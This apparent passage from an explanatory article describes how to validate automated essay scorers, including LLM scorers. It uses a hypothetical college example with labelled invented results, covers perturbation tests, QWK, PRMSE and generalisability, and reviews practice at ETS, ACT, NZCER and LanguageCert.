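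| Extrapolation | The program's scores relate to other measures of writing as human scores do | Raters' scores predict course grades and the program's don't |
| Utilisation | Decisions based on the scores are sound and fair | One group fails more often under the program than others with the same human scores |

QWK belongs to the evaluation step, and a feature battery mostly tests the explanation step.

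Passing every test in a battery would not prove that a score is valid, because the scorer might still give unstable or unfair scores, or ignore a feature that nobody tested. A failure is more decisive. If a sound test shows that a score stays the same when someone ruins an essay's organisation, the claim that the score reflects organisation is wrong.

The evaluation step also assumes that the raters' scores are worth matching. Bejar (2012), in *Rater Cognition*, made the way raters think part of the case for validity. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) credits Bejar with the concept of a first-order validity argument, in which a developer has to support the meaning of the human rating as well as its relationship to the program's score. ETS's list of the necessary evidence, taken from Bennett and Zhang, includes evidence that the rubric covers the whole construct,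 that raters' thinking follows the rubric, that raters score unusual responses accurately, and that all this holds for every important group of test takers.

Research on raters can undermine a validity argument before anyone has tested a scoring program. For example, Ballard found that a rubric's layout affected how severely raters scored, which counts against the assumption that their thinking follows the rubric.

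Even when the ratings are sound, a program's disagreements with raters differ from raters' disagreements with one another. If a testing company assigns essays to raters at random, any student may get the harsh rater. As ETS points out, differences between two raters can then be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance. But a single program scores everyone, so if it undervalues a way of organising essays that some schools teach, students from those schools consistently lose marks.

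### Choosing features and predicting the results

A hypothetical college asks new students to read two short articles about public transport and write an argument based on them. Scores run from 1 to 6, and students who get 3 or less must take a preparatory writing course. The college has a scoring program that agrees with its human raters at a QWK of 0.80, and it wants to know what it can use the program's scores for.

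The features come from the construct, which the college's rubric describes as grammar, organisation, development and accurate use of the articles. Accuracy belongs on the list because students have the articles in front of them. The developer picks four alterations:

- adding grammatical errors
- shuffling the sentences
- reversing claims that the student took from the articles
- pasting in a second copy of one paragraph

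The duplicated paragraph tests for a false reward, since it makes the essay longer without developing it.

Before running the program, the developer writes down whether each alteration should raise or lower the score. In this example, all four should lower it. The rubric doesn't specify by how much. The developer can use the average change in the raters' scores as the target, but still has to decide how far the program may deviate from it. The college allows a difference of 0.3 points. If the program rounds its scores to whole numbers, an average error of that size would change roughly three scores in ten by a point.

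For agreement statistics, ETS likewise recommends that everyone with an interest in the scores agree on the thresholds before the evaluation, so that the results can't influence the choice. ETS also says that the right threshold depends on the test's stakes and on how much the automated score contributes to the final result. The college's 0.3 would be too lenient for a test that decided university admission by itself.

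The change in the raters' scores is a target for the program only if the raters noticed the alteration. If they don't lower their scores for reversed claims, they may have judged the claims unimportant, or they may not have checked them against the articles. The developer has to find out which before judging the program.

### Making the altered essays

The college takes 200 essays with scores of 3 or more, because an essay that already has a 1 can't score any lower. Correcting the errors in weaker essays would test the program's response to grammar at the lower end of the scale.

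Each altered copy of an essay should differ from the original in only one respect. Wang and colleagues criticised the tests by Kabra, Singla and their colleagues for not controlling other influences on the score. Wang's team checked the language of their own rewrites and used a language model to compare each rewrite's overall meaning with the original's. A developer can discard a set of grammar alterations if they also shorten the essays.

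Some changes need a control copy. When the change reverses an essay's claims, the control paraphrases the original claims instead. This shows whether the program marks down any essay that has been edited.

The developer should also make each alteration at several strengths. Suppose the college adds errors to 10, 25 and 50 per cent of an essay's sentences, and its raters lower their scores by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 points. A program that lowered its scores by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 would follow the raters closely. One that lowered them by 0, 0 and 1.1 would do equally well if the developer tested only the strongest version, but it would miss the mild differences that separate most real essays. Walsh and Ivan's scorer showed a similar pattern, barely reacting to misspelling until it was severe.

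### Scoring both versions

The raters should be trained, and they should not know which essays are altered. The simplest way to keep them from knowing is to mix the copies into ordinary marking and never give a rater two versions of the same essay. If two raters score each version, 200 originals and four altered copies of each require 2,000 ratings. At two and a half minutes per rating, that is about 83 hours of work, not counting the control copies and milder alterations.

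The program has to score each version more than once if its output varies. A large language model may give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, and averaging several runs reduces the effect of this noise on the comparison. In 2021, ETS could still list as an advantage of automated scoring that identical responses get identical scores unless the model changes.

Consistency across runs is only a small part of reliability, however. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows why in a tutorial with simulated data. The simulation has three models scoring 120 short written requests. Each model uses four wordings of the same instructions and scores every response five times with each wording. For any one model and wording, the five runs agree very closely, with reliability between 0.91 and 0.94. But another model, or another wording, would put the responses in a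 somewhat different order. Kishore measures this with a generalisability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\text{variance between responses}}{\text{variance between responses} + \text{variance from error}}$$

In the simulation, the variance between responses is 1.089. The error variance for a single score is 0.386, of which only 0.108 comes from variation between runs. The coefficient is therefore 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Using five runs reduces the 0.108 to about 0.022 but doesn't change the rest of the error.

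| Wordings | Models | Runs of each combination | Scores per response | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Kishore chose the amounts of error when generating the data, so these figures illustrate the method and aren't estimates for any real scorer. But the arithmetic applies to any scorer with this pattern of error. Repeating a run can't remove a bias that one model shows on every run.

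If the college always uses one model with one set of instructions, its battery only has to test that combination, but the result applies to no other. When the supplier updates the model or someone edits the instructions, the college has to run the battery again. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends studies of whether a language model's scores stay consistent over time, a kind of evidence it doesn't list for older scoring programs.

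### Comparing the changes

The table gives invented results for the strongest version of each alteration. The ratio is the program's average score change divided by the raters'. A ratio of 1 means the program's average score changed as much as the raters' did, 0 means it didn't change, and a negative ratio means it moved in the opposite direction from theirs.

| Alteration | Raters' change | Program's change | Ratio | Program minus raters, with 95% interval |
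|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.92 | +0.1 (−0.07 to 0.27) |
| Shuffled sentences | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.11 | +0.8 (0.63 to 0.97) |
| False facts | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.25 | +0.5 (0.33 to 0.67) |
| Duplicated paragraph | −0.5 | +0.6 | −1.20 | +1.1 (0.93 to 1.27) |

The intervals assume that the difference between the program's change and the raters' has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across the 200 essays. The margin of error is then 1.96 × 1.2/√200, or 0.17 points.

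The program passes the grammar test because the whole interval lies within the 0.3 points that the college allows. It fails the other three tests. Its scores barely change when sentences are reordered and do not fall when claims are false, and both results show construct underrepresentation. The duplicated paragraph reveals construct-irrelevant variance, since students can gain marks by adding text that contributes nothing.

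The ratio makes features easy to compare, but it is unreliable when the raters' change is small. If raters took off 0.1 points and the program took off 0.2, the ratio would be 2, although the difference hardly matters. This is why the college set its limit in points.

A program can fail in all these ways and still reach a QWK of 0.80 because few students in the original sample shuffled their sentences or pasted in a paragraph twice. Suppose the program's scores and the raters' scores have the same mean and a variance of 1. A QWK of 0.80 then means that the average squared gap between them is 0.4, compared with 2 expected by chance. If 1 per cent of students duplicated a paragraph and the program overrated each of them by 1.1 points, the average squared gap would rise by only 0.01 × 1.1² ≈ 0.012, and QWK would drop from 0.80 to about 0.79.

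Averages can also hide differences between groups of students. Half of the college's essays might come from native speakers and half from learners of English. If the program took off 0.4 points less than the raters for native speakers' errors and 0.2 points more for learners' errors, the average difference would be the +0.1 in the table, and the program would look fair on grammar even though it favoured native speakers. With only 100 essays in each group, the margin of error grows to about 0.24 points, so a college making this comparison needs more essays.

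Another objection to the table is that features interact. A reader who can't follow an argument may hardly notice its grammar. To test this, the developer makes a copy of the essay with both faults and compares the points it loses with the sum of the points lost for each fault alone. Suppose raters took off 1.7 points for grammatical errors and shuffled sentences together, 0.4 less than the sum of their separate deductions (1.2 + 0.9). If the program took off 1.2, the sum of its separate deductions (1.1 + 0.1), it would be adding up faults that people judge together. The number of pairs grows from six with four features to 45 with ten, so a developer with a long list should test the pairs that the rubric or the raters' behaviour suggests may interact.

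### Which uses of the score survive

The college should not let the program alone decide who takes the preparatory course. A student with an unrounded score of 3.0 could paste in a copy of one paragraph, get about 3.6, and skip the course when the program rounds this to 4. Raters would have lowered the score. The program would also deduct almost nothing for poor organisation.

Averaging the program's score with one rater's reduces these errors. A duplicated paragraph would then change the score by (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = +0.05, so students would gain almost nothing from it, but they wouldn't be penalized. Shuffled sentences would lower the score by 0.5 points instead of 0.9. Both changes still differ from the raters' by more than 0.3, so by its own standard the college can't use the average either. Some real tests combine human and machine scores in a similar way. Since October 2022, ACT has used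 its CRASE engine for one of the two rater scores on some of its writing essays, and it has since extended this to other testing programmes.

The program could still serve as a check on a rater, an arrangement that ETS also describes. The rater's score counts, and a large disagreement with the program sends the essay to another person. A duplicated paragraph would often trigger a second reading, which costs money but doesn't give the student an undeserved mark. However, the check usually wouldn't catch a rater's failure to notice poor organisation, because the program doesn't detect it either.

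The scores might also be good enough to estimate the average for a large class, if the students have no reason to tailor their essays to the program and it scores groups fairly. They would not be good enough to evaluate a new course on essay organisation, because improvements that raters would notice could leave the program's average score almost unchanged. For the same reason, the college shouldn't offer the score to students as a guide to restructuring their drafts.

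A developer may respond to such results by fixing the program, either by adding a check for repeated paragraphs or by training it on altered essays. Wang and colleagues found that large language models given scored examples or further training could agree closely with human raters and also respond sensibly to altered essays, so a better result after training may be a real improvement. But the program may learn only to recognise the alterations in the battery, which was also a risk in the retraining by Kumar and colleagues.

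The best protection is to keep some types of alteration secret. Testing specialists already evaluate a scorer on essays that its developers didn't use to train it, and they can do the same with alterations. A program trained on exact copies of a paragraph should also be tested on a paragraph that repeats an earlier point in different words. One trained on shuffled sentences should also be tested on an essay whose conclusion comes before its reasons. If the program passes only on the types it was trained on, the result mostly reflects that training, and the college has very little evidence about how it scores essays.

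### How this compares with current practice

The thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer are still common. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them:

- The program and the raters should agree at a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70.
- This agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two raters.
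- The program's average score should be less than 0.15 standard deviations from the raters' average.

The 0.70 standard is roughly the correlation at which the program accounts for half the variation in human scores (0.7² = 0.49). The program would meet all three standards if the college's raters agreed with one another at 0.80 and gave the same average score as the program.

ETS researchers prefer a measure that allows for errors in the human scores, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

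$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error in predicting the true score}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

An essay's true score here is the average it would get from all possible trained raters. The choice of measure can matter a lot. The 2023 memorandum mentions a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

For the college, the average squared gap between the program and a rater is 0.4. If two raters correlate at 0.80, rater error accounts for 0.2 of this. The remaining 0.2 is a quarter of the true-score variance of 0.8, so PRMSE is 0.75. ETS suggests 0.75 as a possible threshold for a fictional high-stakes writing test that averages human and automated scores. The college's program would just reach it, despite rewarding a duplicated paragraph. Kishore builds a similar fault into the simulated scores, which meet all the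 usual agreement benchmarks but rise more with response length than the human scores do.

Besides these coefficients, ETS's guidance covers whether the scorer's features and weights make sense, whether the program gives high scores to nonsense, and how well it handles unusual responses. A developer who followed it could well discover the problem with duplicated paragraphs. Disorganised essays are easier to miss, because the unusual responses in ETS's two fictional case studies are blank, very short, off topic or in the wrong language. For generative AI, the 2025 paper by Casabianca and colleagues adds expert checks of the model's written reasoning, but Doddapaneni and colleagues found that a model can describe an error correctly without lowering the score. The 2025 paper's table of recommended evidence has no entry for altered essays.

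Exam authorities also monitor automated scorers after introducing them. In August 2026, the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 2026) compared human and automated scores on the country's literacy writing assessment, for each part of the rubric and by gender. An earlier review, in February (NZCER, 2026), had identified six outliers. The qualifications authority investigated them and reported that new safeguards would allow problem essays to go to human markers. Such monitoring can reveal faults that affect real students, but not how the scorer would treat an essay that nobody has yet submitted.

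LanguageCert's first validation phase was a large study of agreement, in which Coniam and colleagues compared automated and human scores for 2,394 test takers, who each wrote two pieces. The scorer combines measured language features with BERT. The total scores correlated at 0.87 on both tasks, and the averages differed by about 0.07 standard deviations, well within the usual limit. The scorer gave extreme scores less often than the raters did. Its highest totals on the two tasks were 28 and 27 out of 32, while the raters gave some full marks on both.

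Only about 1.5 per cent of the scripts had a large enough disagreement to require review, compared with about 10 per cent when two people mark them. This comparison favours the program because its scores were compared with final human scores, which came from two markers and, where necessary, a chief examiner. The two individual markers' scores were compared only with each other, before any moderation. Coniam and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as a foundation for later work. The second phase will compare the program with several independent raters, and the third will examine fairness to different groups.

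Agreement was weakest on organisation and coherence, with correlations of about 0.75, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 on the other criteria. These correlations can't show whether the program responds to organisation at all. LanguageCert could test this in the second phase, when several raters will already be scoring the same scripts independently. It could mix in copies with reordered sentences and check whether the program's organisation score falls when the raters' scores do.
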